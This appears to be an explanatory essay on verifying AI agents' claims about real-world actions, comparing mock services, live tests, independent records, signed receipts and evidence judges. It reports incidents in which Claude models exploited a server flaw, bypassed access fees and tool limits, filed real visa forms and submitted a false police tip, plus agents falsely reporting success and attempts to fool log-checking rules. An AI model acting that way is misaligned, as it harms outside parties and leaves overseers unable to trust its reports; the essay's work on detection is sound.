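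A more detailed mock could keep the refund pending, move a simulated clock forward by 10 days and then report a failure. The grader could check what the agent told the customer at each stage. This would let a training run test whether agents distinguish an accepted refund from a completed one, without the long waits that real payments involve.

However detailed a mock is, its records cover only what happened in the test. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 mock refunds and makes a false report about 20 of them. If it behaves the same way with real customers, a shop should expect about one false report in every 50 refunds, which could help it decide whether to use the agent. The agent may behave differently, though, if it can recognise a mock. The mock's database also can't show whether the agent emailed a particular real customer. To check that, the shop has to look at the real mail server's log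 or the customer's mailbox.

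## The case for real services with accounts the grader controls

In live testing, a grader can use a test customer whose card and inbox belong to the grader. It can then check whether a refund and an email arrived without asking anyone for access. If everything goes to plan, the test affects no outsider.

### What only the real service can show

A mock fails only in the ways its author thought of. A real mail provider may delay a message from an unfamiliar sender, file it as spam or refuse it. A bank may decline a card without giving a reason. A website may limit how often a program can call it, change a form overnight, or show a puzzle to block bots. Developers can copy any of these behaviors into a mock once they know about them, but they often discover them by using the real service.

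These surprises also affect whether an agent's claims are true. On a real mail system some messages bounce, so an agent that checks for bounces will report more accurately than one that does not. A live test can reveal this difference even if nobody designed it to.

A real service can change over time, which makes scores from different days harder to compare. If an agent's score falls between Monday and Friday, the agent may have become worse or the service may have changed. A developer who wants to compare two agents should therefore run them at the same time.

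### Owning the other end

For email, the grader can create a new address for each run, so any message arriving there belongs to that run. It then checks the inbox and the spam folder, counts the messages and reads the amount in the text. A missing message is weaker evidence than one that arrived, because under the mail standard servers should keep retrying a delayed message for four or five days. The sending server's log shows whether a message is still waiting or the agent never sent one.

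The grader can also set up an address that rejects mail and give it to the agent. The agent then receives a real bounce, perhaps several minutes after its email tool returned a success message, and the grader can see whether the agent corrects its report.

For payments, the grader needs its own merchant account and card. The money then moves between its accounts, and the main cost is the non-refundable processing fee. If the fee is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, a 40-dollar payment costs 1.46 dollars, so an evaluation with 500 runs would cost 730 dollars. A training run of two million attempts, as in CUA-GYM, would cost about 3 million dollars.

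The provider's terms may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. According to Stripe's testing documentation, the company's services agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details. A grader that circulates real money among accounts it controls therefore needs a provider that allows it.

For software deployment, the usual controlled recipient is a staging server, which runs the same software as the public service but has no public users. The grader can send requests to the server and check that the new version answers them correctly. This tests the real deployment tools and can reveal failures such as a stalled rollout, but it doesn't show how the new version behaves under the load of real users.

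A small spending cap limits how much money the agent can lose by mistake, but it doesn't limit the harm from an email. The card issuer or the bank should enforce the cap, because the agent may be able to change a limit in its own software. A cap can also hide a mistake. If a card has a 50-dollar limit and the agent tries to pay a 40-dollar bill twice, the issuer declines the second payment and the final balance looks correct. To catch the error, the grader has to check declined payments as well.

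The agent must not have the password to the customer's mailbox, or it could plant or delete evidence. Its connection must also reach only the services in the test, or the agent could mistype an address and email a stranger about a refund. A mail relay can refuse every address the grader does not own and record the refusals, so the grader can score such mistakes without any message reaching a stranger.

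### Test modes run by the provider

Payment companies offer an intermediate option. Stripe gives each business a separate set of test keys, which are credentials for a version of the service that moves no money. The agent sends requests in the usual format, and Stripe checks them and returns simulated payments, customers and refunds. PayPal has a similar sandbox with invented buyers and sellers.

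A test mode is a mock, but the company that runs the real service maintains it. An outside developer who builds a mock of Stripe may misunderstand a rule about partial refunds, but Stripe is much less likely to get its own rules wrong.

The tester picks a card number to produce either a successful payment or a particular kind of decline. According to Stripe's documentation, refunds to most test cards succeed immediately and never change status. Two cards imitate the slower behaviour of real refunds. A refund to one starts as "pending" and later succeeds, while a refund to the other starts as "succeeded" and later changes to "failed".

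The test card whose refund fails late is useful for grading claims because it exposes an agent that treats "succeeded" as proof that the money has arrived. With the ordinary test cards, the refund's status never shows this mistake.

Stripe's test mode leaves out the card networks and the banks, so no bank decides whether to approve the charge, no money settles, and no statement shows a credit. It also has stricter rate limits than live mode, so an agent may get "too many requests" errors that a real shop would not. Stripe doesn't automatically email receipts for test payments, so an agent that relies on Stripe to notify the customer would leave the mailbox empty in the test, although the same approach might work in a real shop.

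### The refund and the email again

For the shop's 40-dollar refund, the grader can now see further than the shop could, but how much further depends on whether it uses a test mode or a card of its own:

| Level | Refund in Stripe's test mode | Refund to a card the grader holds | Email to a mailbox the grader holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The call in the trajectory | The call in the trajectory | The call in the trajectory |
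| Accepted | Stripe's test record | The processor's live record | The log of the sending server |
| Completed | A simulated status | The card statement | The message in the mailbox |
| Lasting | A simulated late failure, with the special card | The statement and the processor's record after 30 days | The message, still in the mailbox |

Real accounts help most with the row for completed actions. The grader can usually read the email within minutes, which is fast enough for many training runs. The card statement is equally direct evidence, but it can take up to 10 business days, so this check is better suited to an evaluation before a product launch than to training. The grader should also compare the whole statement before and after, in case the refund was made as a reversal.

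An account the grader controls provides evidence about the agent, but only indirect evidence about other customers. For example, a message may reach the grader's mailbox while a customer's stricter spam filter blocks the same text. Using test mailboxes from several mail providers reduces this problem.

### When the service belongs to someone else

For live testing to be safe, the agent must reach only accounts that the grader controls. In 2026, several of Anthropic's evaluations let Claude models act on other people's websites.

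Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

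According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false murder tip through a Philadelphia police form. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

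One of the pages had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description of the perpetrator. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

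The police dated the tip to 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, but a note in Anthropic's report, which Bot Mutiny quotes, gives October 8. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

ABC News reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. A grader that scored this run by whether the website accepted the form would probably have recorded a success. It could not have checked the spam folder, which only the police could see, and it could not have withdrawn the tip. A test form on the grader's own website would have shown where the submission went, without any risk of wasting a detective's time.

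The visa applications are less well documented. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filled out applications on the US State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications, all for nonimmigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department had not processed any of them when reviewers found them.

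The reason for the filings is uncertain. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, writes that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. Cross writes for a small outlet, and neither EconoTimes nor the New York Times passage that Political Wire quotes mentions the failed practice environments, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, the tests were not meant to be live, and the agents used the real service in place of a broken mock.

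Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic has also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. It has built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests.

### Was live testing at fault?

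A defender of live testing can reply that these were failures of containment. Neither the police nor the State Department was a controlled recipient. If the agent's connection had allowed only a list of test sites, neither form would have gone out, and the agent could still have used real mail and payment services.

Anthropic's own earlier diagnosis partly supports this reply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, followed separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. Its new practices for outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards include:

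- running the agent without internet access by default, and verifying this before each evaluation
- confirming that the task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline
- stating which targets, actions and networks the agent may use
- monitoring the run as it happens, and ending it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The advice about solvable tasks fits the unconfirmed account of the visa forms. If the grader had checked whether the practice page had loaded, and stopped the run if it had not, the agent would have had no reason to look for the real page.

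The same document makes an exception for evaluations that need the internet. Anthropic wrote that it would work with outside evaluators on these tests to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went outside its scope. So at the end of August, the company still thought some evaluations needed live access.

Simulated tests can fail in this way too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A test that uses mock services therefore still needs a closed network.

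But containment is only part of the explanation. Anthropic attributed the earlier incidents to operational security and to two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It described most of the behaviours in the October report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent with this tendency will test the limits of any sandbox, and a shop that later uses the agent will have no sealed sandbox to protect its customers.

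Clearer instructions have a similar limit. PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, summarises Anthropic's view in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) as being that precise task boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The instructions in the police case already listed five kinds of forbidden action, but not the harmful one.

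The reply about containment is therefore convincing for a test with a fixed set of recipients. The refund and the email need one payment processor, one mail relay and a few mailboxes, and a developer can block everything else. The reply is much weaker for a test of whether an agent can handle any page on the web. A list of allowed sites would defeat the purpose of that test, and the grader cannot own every form the agent might find. The test could let the agent read public pages but hold back every submission, as an outbox does with email. But some reading also causes harm. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database without paying the required fee.

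### What disconnecting costs

Without live access, an evaluation loses the evidence in the last two rows of the table for any service the developer cannot run itself. The grader cannot check whether a test card receives a credit or whether a commercial mail provider filters a message. The developer also no longer finds out when a website changes. Cutting off internet access completely rules out Stripe's test mode too, because the agent has to reach Stripe's servers to use it.

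Tests on a closed network can still be partly realistic. A developer can install real mail software, with one server for the shop and another for the customer, and the agent will meet real delays and bounces. Staging servers also work without a public connection. Email and deployment tests therefore lose less realism than payment tests, because nobody can install a card network in a laboratory.

The largest loss from using mocks may be information about misbehaviour. In another case from the October report, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool. It found a script on the university's server that returned any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered a flaw that let the model run commands. Someone building a mock of that tool would have had little reason to include the faulty script. The same is true of the working access tokens that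 Claude Mythos 5 found in the settings of a local government's property map.

Developers can rebuild such cases after they happen. In August, Anthropic tested models in simulations based partly on real incidents, with another language model inventing every tool reply. One model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in exploitable environments, tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. So simulations can bring out serious misbehaviour in at least some models, but these scenarios drew on incidents that had already happened on real systems.

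A reasonable compromise is to train the agent on mocks and check whether its reports are true in a smaller number of live tests, using accounts the grader owns and with every other connection closed. A few hundred live tests would cost little and could show whether the agent honestly reports real bounces and declined payments. Anthropic's suspension currently prevents even these tests in its internal evaluations, unless the company can run the services on its own network.

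## The case for records written by someone other than the agent

A shop whose agent serves real customers can check many of the agent's claims against records kept by the systems that carry out the actions, even though it cannot open customers' mailboxes or read their bank statements. A payment processor keeps an entry for every refund, a mail gateway logs every message it passes on, an authorisation server stores every permission it issues, and a hosting platform logs every deployment.

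A grader can read these records without repeating the action. The agent cannot edit them, so it cannot make them match a false claim. They also concern the actual customer, unlike the records of a mock or a test account.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second record helps. They made a harness, the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the only log of the run, falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it invented a sentence. Each log entry contained a hash of the one before, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so that later edits could be detected. All 28 hash chains passed verification because the entries were already false when the harness computed the hashes. A ledger kept outside the harness, which recorded the traffic with the model, the programs started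 and the files changed, exposed all 28 false logs.

In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered logs and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. Language models that read the logs without the ledger did much worse. Two of them detected 49 per cent of the alterations, and a third detected 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered logs.

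The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted, which was that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record outside the harness. Their ledger could run alongside the agent because the tasks involved code on a local machine. But for a refund or an email, the second record has to come from the company that handles the payment or message.

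### Matching claims to records

To check a claim, the grader turns the agent's sentence into details that it can look up:

| Claim | Who keeps the record | Details to match |
|---|---|---|
| "I refunded the 40 dollars" | Payment processor | Refund number, original charge, amount, time |
| "I emailed the customer" | Mail gateway | Message number, recipient, time, hash of the content |
| "The manager approved it" | Authorisation server | Permission number, approver, approved amount, time of approval |
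| "I deployed the new version" | Hosting platform | Service, hash of the software, time, rollout status |

An identifier finds the right entry fastest, but the other details must match too. Otherwise an agent could cite the number of a real refund on a different order. The hash lets the grader confirm that the gateway delivered the right invoice without keeping a copy of it. Even a small change alters the hash, so if the gateway adds a footer to each message, the grader should compare the hash of the attachment instead of the whole email.

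Each ledger entry should support only one claim. Dai and colleagues gave a language model their rules for comparing logs with the ledger and asked it to add false log entries that the rules would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied genuine sentences succeeded, because the ledger contained those sentences. After they let each ledger entry count only once, all 50 new attempts failed. Similarly, if an agent claims it made two 40-dollar refunds to one customer, the payment processor's records should contain two matching entries.

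The grader should also check the agent's claims against the records to find false reports, and the records against the claims to find actions the agent did not report. Suppose the agent's first refund request times out, it sends another, and both go through. The report "I refunded the 40 dollars" matches an entry, so the grader will find the second payment only by looking for unclaimed entries. This search works best if the agent has its own login, because staff refunds made through a shared login will look like the agent's unreported ones.

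If a claim has no matching entry, it may be false, or the record may be late or incomplete.

### When records can settle a claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what has to be in place before records can settle a claim. They adapt a rule from professional auditing, under which an auditor first confirms that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. A claim is auditable if it specifies four elements before anyone reaches a verdict:

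- the policy that the agent should follow, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which named writers must be able to supply
- the rule for deciding.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the logs show. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but does not specify which records settle a particular claim.

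They then define three verdicts for a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

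Zhao and colleagues' main example is a firm that states, "a person approves every external email". They constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example explains the method but does not measure how well it works. The firm's policy requires a permission from the authorisation server, called a grant, that specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met this policy. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

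At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists an email tool and an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent's claim is true, because the configuration does not record which emails were sent.

All three logs are consistent for one email. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an attachment with the right hash to the right recipient. This email met the policy, but the claim about March also depends on every other delivery.

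Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no grant. This one email is enough to contradict the claim about March. The user may have wanted to send it, but nobody approved it in the way the policy requires.

For a third email, the agent's log contains no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may still have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

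In the last state, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email also remains undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

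Zhao and colleagues prove that a sound decision rule can call a claim supported only if three conditions hold. A rule is sound if it never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted. In their model, the agent and the team that runs it write their own log and may leave actions out. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's side cannot alter those records.

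The proofs rest on the fact that a rule reading only the records must give the same verdict for any two histories that leave the same records. Suppose two possible histories of March would leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule has to answer "undecidable".

The first condition is independent coverage. If an agent could send an unapproved email without changing any independent record, those records could be the same whether its claim to have sent none is true or false, so no sound rule can support the claim. Requiring every email to pass through a gateway solves this problem, because the gateway's log would show the unapproved email.

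The second is authorisation bound to arguments, which are the details that determine an action's effect, such as a recipient or an amount. If the independent record says only that a manager approved "a refund", a grader cannot tell whether the manager approved 40 dollars or 400. If the policy requires approval of the amount, that record cannot support the claim that the refund was authorised.

The third reason to have someone else write the record is that an agent's log can be intact but incomplete. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log from later changes. But if the agent sends an email and never logs it, the entries are the same as if it had never sent the email, so the signature is still valid. Giving an outsider a copy of the log doesn't help, because the copy is missing the same entry.

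Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and the complete log of grants contains no approval for it, then the records rule out the agent's claim that the email was approved.

The proofs are short and, given their assumptions, convincing. However, they assume that the agent's side may hide an action but never records one it did not take, which excludes false success. The same reasoning still applies to false success, because an agent can write "I emailed the customer" whether or not it did. Its log may be identical in both cases, so a grader needs the gateway's log to tell them apart. If that log is complete and shows no such message, the agent's claim is false.

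Zhao and colleagues present the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they have not tested the method. They propose testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why the signer must be outside the agent's control

A grader may not have direct access to another company's log. A signed receipt, a small record of one action, can serve as evidence instead. The signer uses a secret key, so a valid signature shows that someone with that key signed exactly this content.

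A signature proves only who wrote a statement. A lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie" (Ghosh, 2026, *PCM*). If an agent holds the key and signs "I refunded the customer", the signature is valid whether or not the refund happened.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) places software between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, this software hashes the arguments, forwards the call, and hashes the result. A separate verifier then signs a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, both hashes and the time. If the agent requested a $40 refund but reports requesting $35, a grader can hash a $35 request and see that it does not match the receipt. Simpler models, called audit agents, also compare the receipts with a specification of what the agent may do.

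In 150 test episodes, Gupta's system took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a rule violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. These results should be treated with caution because the paper's text and tables do not match. The false-alarm rate is below 7 per cent in the text but 9 per cent in the table, and the time to stop a violation is about six seconds in the text but 9.2 in the table. The improvement in detection time over log monitoring is 12.4 per cent in the text, but the table's figures imply 45 per cent. The experiments did not test whether outside actions such as refunds had happened.

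What a receipt can establish depends on who signs it:

| Signer | What a valid receipt establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent made this statement | The statement may be false |
| The software that runs the agent | That software recorded this call and result | The operator may have altered the software |
| A separate signer between agent and tools | This call passed through the signer and returned this result | The agent may have acted by another route, or the service's reply may be wrong |
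| The service that received the call | The service recorded this request and outcome | The service may be mistaken or dishonest |

Even the kind of record in the second row catches a model that invents a tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent signs the receipts with a key that the model cannot read. If the model cites a receipt that does not exist, a simple lookup will show this. The system protects well against a confused model, but it does not protect against a dishonest operator.

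*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes the arrangement in the last row. The payment service signs a receipt of the refund request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The service received the request, and neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says such records should let a verifier detect any attempt, after a run, to deny that an action occurred or to change its inputs, outputs or position in the sequence. This guarantee covers what the system logged at the time, so checking it doesn't require running the agent again.

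### A protocol that compares the claim with the evidence

A genuine receipt can accompany a false claim. Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), addresses this problem for agents that pass claims to each other. For example, one agent might ask another for a refund and say that a manager has approved it, but the receiving agent has no direct way to know whether that is true.

In PCM, a signing service outside the agent's control holds every key and keeps the log. The sending agent attaches records from the log to its claim, and the receiver checks that the records are genuine, belong to the sender's run and establish what the claim states. The service marks who reported each result, because a result can prove a claim if it came from a separate program that ran the tool, but never if the agent reported it about its own work. The receiver labels each claim proven, unproven or failed.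 Claims with no evidence beyond the agent's own report count as unproven, and claims with invalid evidence count as failed.

Approvals show why the comparison has to be strict. An agent chooses the names of its tool calls, so it could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", ask a person to approve it, and then present the approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the tool call, the request to the person and the person's answer. An early version left the receiver to compare amounts and accepted a 5-dollar approval in support of a 50-dollar request. Ghosh then added a check that the approval covers the actual request, which puts Zhao and colleagues' second condition into practice.

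To test PCM, Ghosh ran real software tests, web requests, file writes and approvals, and made 926 messages from them, 712 of which were false. Most of the false messages were genuine ones that had been edited. PCM accepted 10 of the false messages, while a receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643. Ghosh also modelled SCITT, a standard for publishing signed statements in a log, and found that a receiver using its receipts would accept 550. That receiver could confirm that a record was in the log, but it had no rule for deciding whether the record supported the claim.

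All 10 accepted lies used stale evidence. Five cited a passing test run, although someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. The other five cited the first version of a file that the agent had since overwritten. An old "succeeded" record for a refund that later failed would cause the same error. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, but only a newer record can show the change.

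PCM also proved 76 of 78 honest claims. The other two concerned web pages that returned a "not found" error, which the protocol wrongly treated as a failure to reach the site.

These are strong results for the lies Ghosh chose to include, but PCM recognises only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. PCM can prove that a manager approved a refund, but it has no claim type for whether the refund reached the customer or an email arrived. Even if someone added these types, the evidence would still have to come from the payment processor or the mail system.

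Deployment is closer to what PCM already covers. Ghosh compares PCM's rule about self-reported results with SLSA, a software supply-chain standard that requires the build platform to write the record of how it built a program. A grader can likewise read the rollout status from the hosting platform and ignore the success message that the agent's script prints.

### Where outside records fall short

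If a grader checks the processor's records before a new refund appears there, a true claim can look false, so the grader should return "undecidable" and check again later. If Figuera's public log of receipts is empty, the agent may have done nothing or may have used services that issue no receipts. The log's operator could also return 10 receipts when 20 exist, and each of the 10 would pass every check. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log or by asking services to publish each receipt in several logs.

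A complete record may also describe an earlier stage than the claim does. A gateway's "delivered" entry often means only that the next mail server accepted the message, so it is good evidence for "I sent the email" but weaker evidence for "the customer received it". Zhao and colleagues' example doesn't have this problem because the firm's policy governs sending.

Forgery is mainly a risk when the agent supplies the confirmation. An agent with an email tool could write a convincing refund notice and save it as evidence. The grader should fetch the refund record from the payment processor, using a login that the agent doesn't have, or verify the processor's signature. PCM accepted none of the 60 test messages with forged or missing signatures.

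Neither precaution helps if the third party is wrong or dishonest. Zhao and colleagues' proofs assume accurate independent records, and Figuera assumes at least one service is honest. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. That works for a refund, which the processor and the bank both record, but less well for an email that passes through a single gateway.

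Another experiment by Dai and colleagues shows why the second writer's position matters. They altered a harness so that it reported a failing test as passed to both the model and the log. The record of traffic with the model contained the same false result. The ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded, and this revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For a refund, the customer's bank statement is similarly closer to the result than the processor's first reply.

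Whether a record is independent also depends on who is relying on it. A shop can check its agent against the log from its own mail gateway, as long as the agent cannot change that log. A customer in a dispute with the shop has less reason to trust the log, because the shop controls both the log and the agent.

More records also mean more data about customers. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link a person's activities, and recommends limits on access, collection and storage time. Hashing the data may not hide it, because an outsider could hash every plausible refund amount until one matched. PCM mixes a secret random value into the hash to prevent this. Figuera encrypts the contents of each receipt, but the public log still shows which service signed it.

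These records take little computing time or storage. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and produced less than half a kilobyte of data. A PCM message with one claim about an action or approval is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to check. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough.

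Cooperation from services is harder to obtain. Figuera writes that none had adopted the protocol in 2026 and that they have little reason to. Most organizations can start with the records their payment and mail providers already keep. Checks that need a bank's help are slow, so a grader might use them only on a sample of runs.

### A genuine purchase that the user did not want

Payment records don't show whether the user wanted the purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent, "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it." The agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a general permission that the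 user gave weeks earlier.

Luitel proposes attaching one task reference number to every request, so that all three companies record the same number. The agent's provider would sign a record linking that number to the user, the agent and the limits of the task. The shop would check those limits before accepting an order, so a limit of "do not buy" would stop the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already provides part of this. It is designed to base payments on "Verifiable Intent", not on a guess about what a language model's output meant. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two signed authorisations, called mandates, for a purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers paying for it. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can use them for a different basket.

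In AP2, if the user is present, they approve the final basket on a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise, they approve limits in advance, and the agent signs a purchase that falls within them. The shop and the payment processor return receipts, each containing the hash of its mandate. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes to confirm that the authorisations, the basket and the receipts belong together. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how to handle disputes or how long companies must keep the evidence.

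For the shirt, this is much better evidence than a charge on a statement. If the user never authorised a purchase, the agent has no valid mandate, and a shop that follows AP2 will refuse the order. But if the user had earlier approved a mandate for buying shirts under 30 dollars, the agent might still use it after the user says "do not buy", and all the signatures would be valid.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identify a related weakness in *Beyond the Mandate*. AP2 protects a mandate once someone has signed it, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that shaped it. An attacker who manipulates that material can lead the agent to prepare an authorisation for something the user did not intend. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying AP2. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system, because no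 complete public deployment was available.

AP2 also covers less than a general check on agents' claims would. In Ghosh's benchmark, a model of AP2's checks caught 208 of the 712 lies, and nearly all of those it caught were about grants and approvals. It caught none of the 450 lies about tests, websites and files, which AP2 was not designed to cover.

A grader can use AP2's receipts to check the claim "I bought the shirt", but needs the user's original request to check "I bought the shirt you asked for". If the user asked for a warm shirt under 30 dollars and the approved mandate limits only the price, a thin shirt for 25 dollars would satisfy the mandate.

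## The case for judging the evidence the agent supplies

Some actions leave no outside record that a grader can read. For Claude's false tip to the police, for example, a grader at Anthropic would have had only the recording of the run. The same problem arises when an agent types a question into a company's support chat, or fills in a form that returns a confirmation page and sends no email. A shop may also care whether the agent read the refund policy before it promised the customer 40 dollars. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) points out that many such steps leave no record in the final state.

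In these cases the grader has to judge evidence from the run itself, such as logs, screenshots, saved files and the agent's own words. The best argument for doing so is that a language model can read screenshots from any website, while a mock covers only one service and a payment record only one processor.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how well careful reading of the evidence can work. Its Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, so the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and gives screenshots priority over the agent's claims. On two sets of web tasks, with 140 and 106 runs, it passed 1 and 8 per cent respectively of the runs that people had marked as failures, but it also rejected about a third of those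 they had marked as successes. Overall, it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

A grader can also still use a recording after the website changes. The judge in *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) never returns to the live site, so anyone can repeat its judgement later. It checks whether the agent saw the evidence the task required, and whether that evidence supports the answer. In one run, an agent reported that WebMD, a health website, recognises burnout as a real medical condition. The agent had seen only a page of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", so nothing in its run supported the answer. The judge agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time in a sample of 126 runs.

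Both studies compare the judge with people who looked at the same recordings. If a shop's website shows "refund issued" and the bank later rejects the payment, the judge and the people will both wrongly conclude that the refund went through.

Cost is a weaker argument for judging evidence. Sanayei and colleagues' grader, Sauron, cost $298 to grade 100 runs with its best model. At that price, grading a training run the size of CUA-GYM's would cost about $6 million. ClawEnvKit's mock environments cost less than 10 cents each to generate, and a trainer can reuse them. Judging evidence is therefore cheaper mainly when there are many different services and few runs on each.

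### How much of the evidence the agent controls

The evidence in a run ranges from replies that outside services wrote to sentences that the agent made up. From strongest to weakest, the usual kinds are:

| Evidence | What the agent controls | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs logged by the surrounding software | Which tools it calls, and with what arguments | A command can print an invented message |
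| Screenshots taken by that software | Which page is open, and when | The page may show success before the action fails |
| Files the agent saved | Potentially all of the content | The agent may have written the file itself |
| Quotations the agent selected | The choice of passage and its wording | The agent can omit an error or change a figure |
| The agent's final summary | Everything | The agent can report an action it never attempted |

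Suppose an agent requests a refund through Stripe, and Stripe returns "succeeded". The software that runs the agent logs this reply before the model reads it, and the agent later pastes the same reply into its report. The logged text exists only because a tool returned it, but the model generated the pasted text and could have done so without contacting Stripe. Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely to exist if the claim were false, and an agent can easily produce a pasted receipt whether or not the refund succeeded.

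The log has to include each call as well as its output, because an agent can run a command that prints "refund succeeded" and so produce a genuine tool output with a false message. A grader that reads the command will notice this. The grader also has to trust the software that writes the log, and Dai and colleagues showed that this software can leave out calls.

A saved file is better evidence than a quotation because a real download keeps its context, but the grader needs the log to tell a download from a file the agent wrote. A quotation becomes much stronger if the grader can find the original. Sauron requires every claim to cite a location in the log or the environment, then retrieves the content and compares it with the claim. In one example, it cannot retrieve the source cited for a claim that the agent emailed a report, so it rejects the claim.

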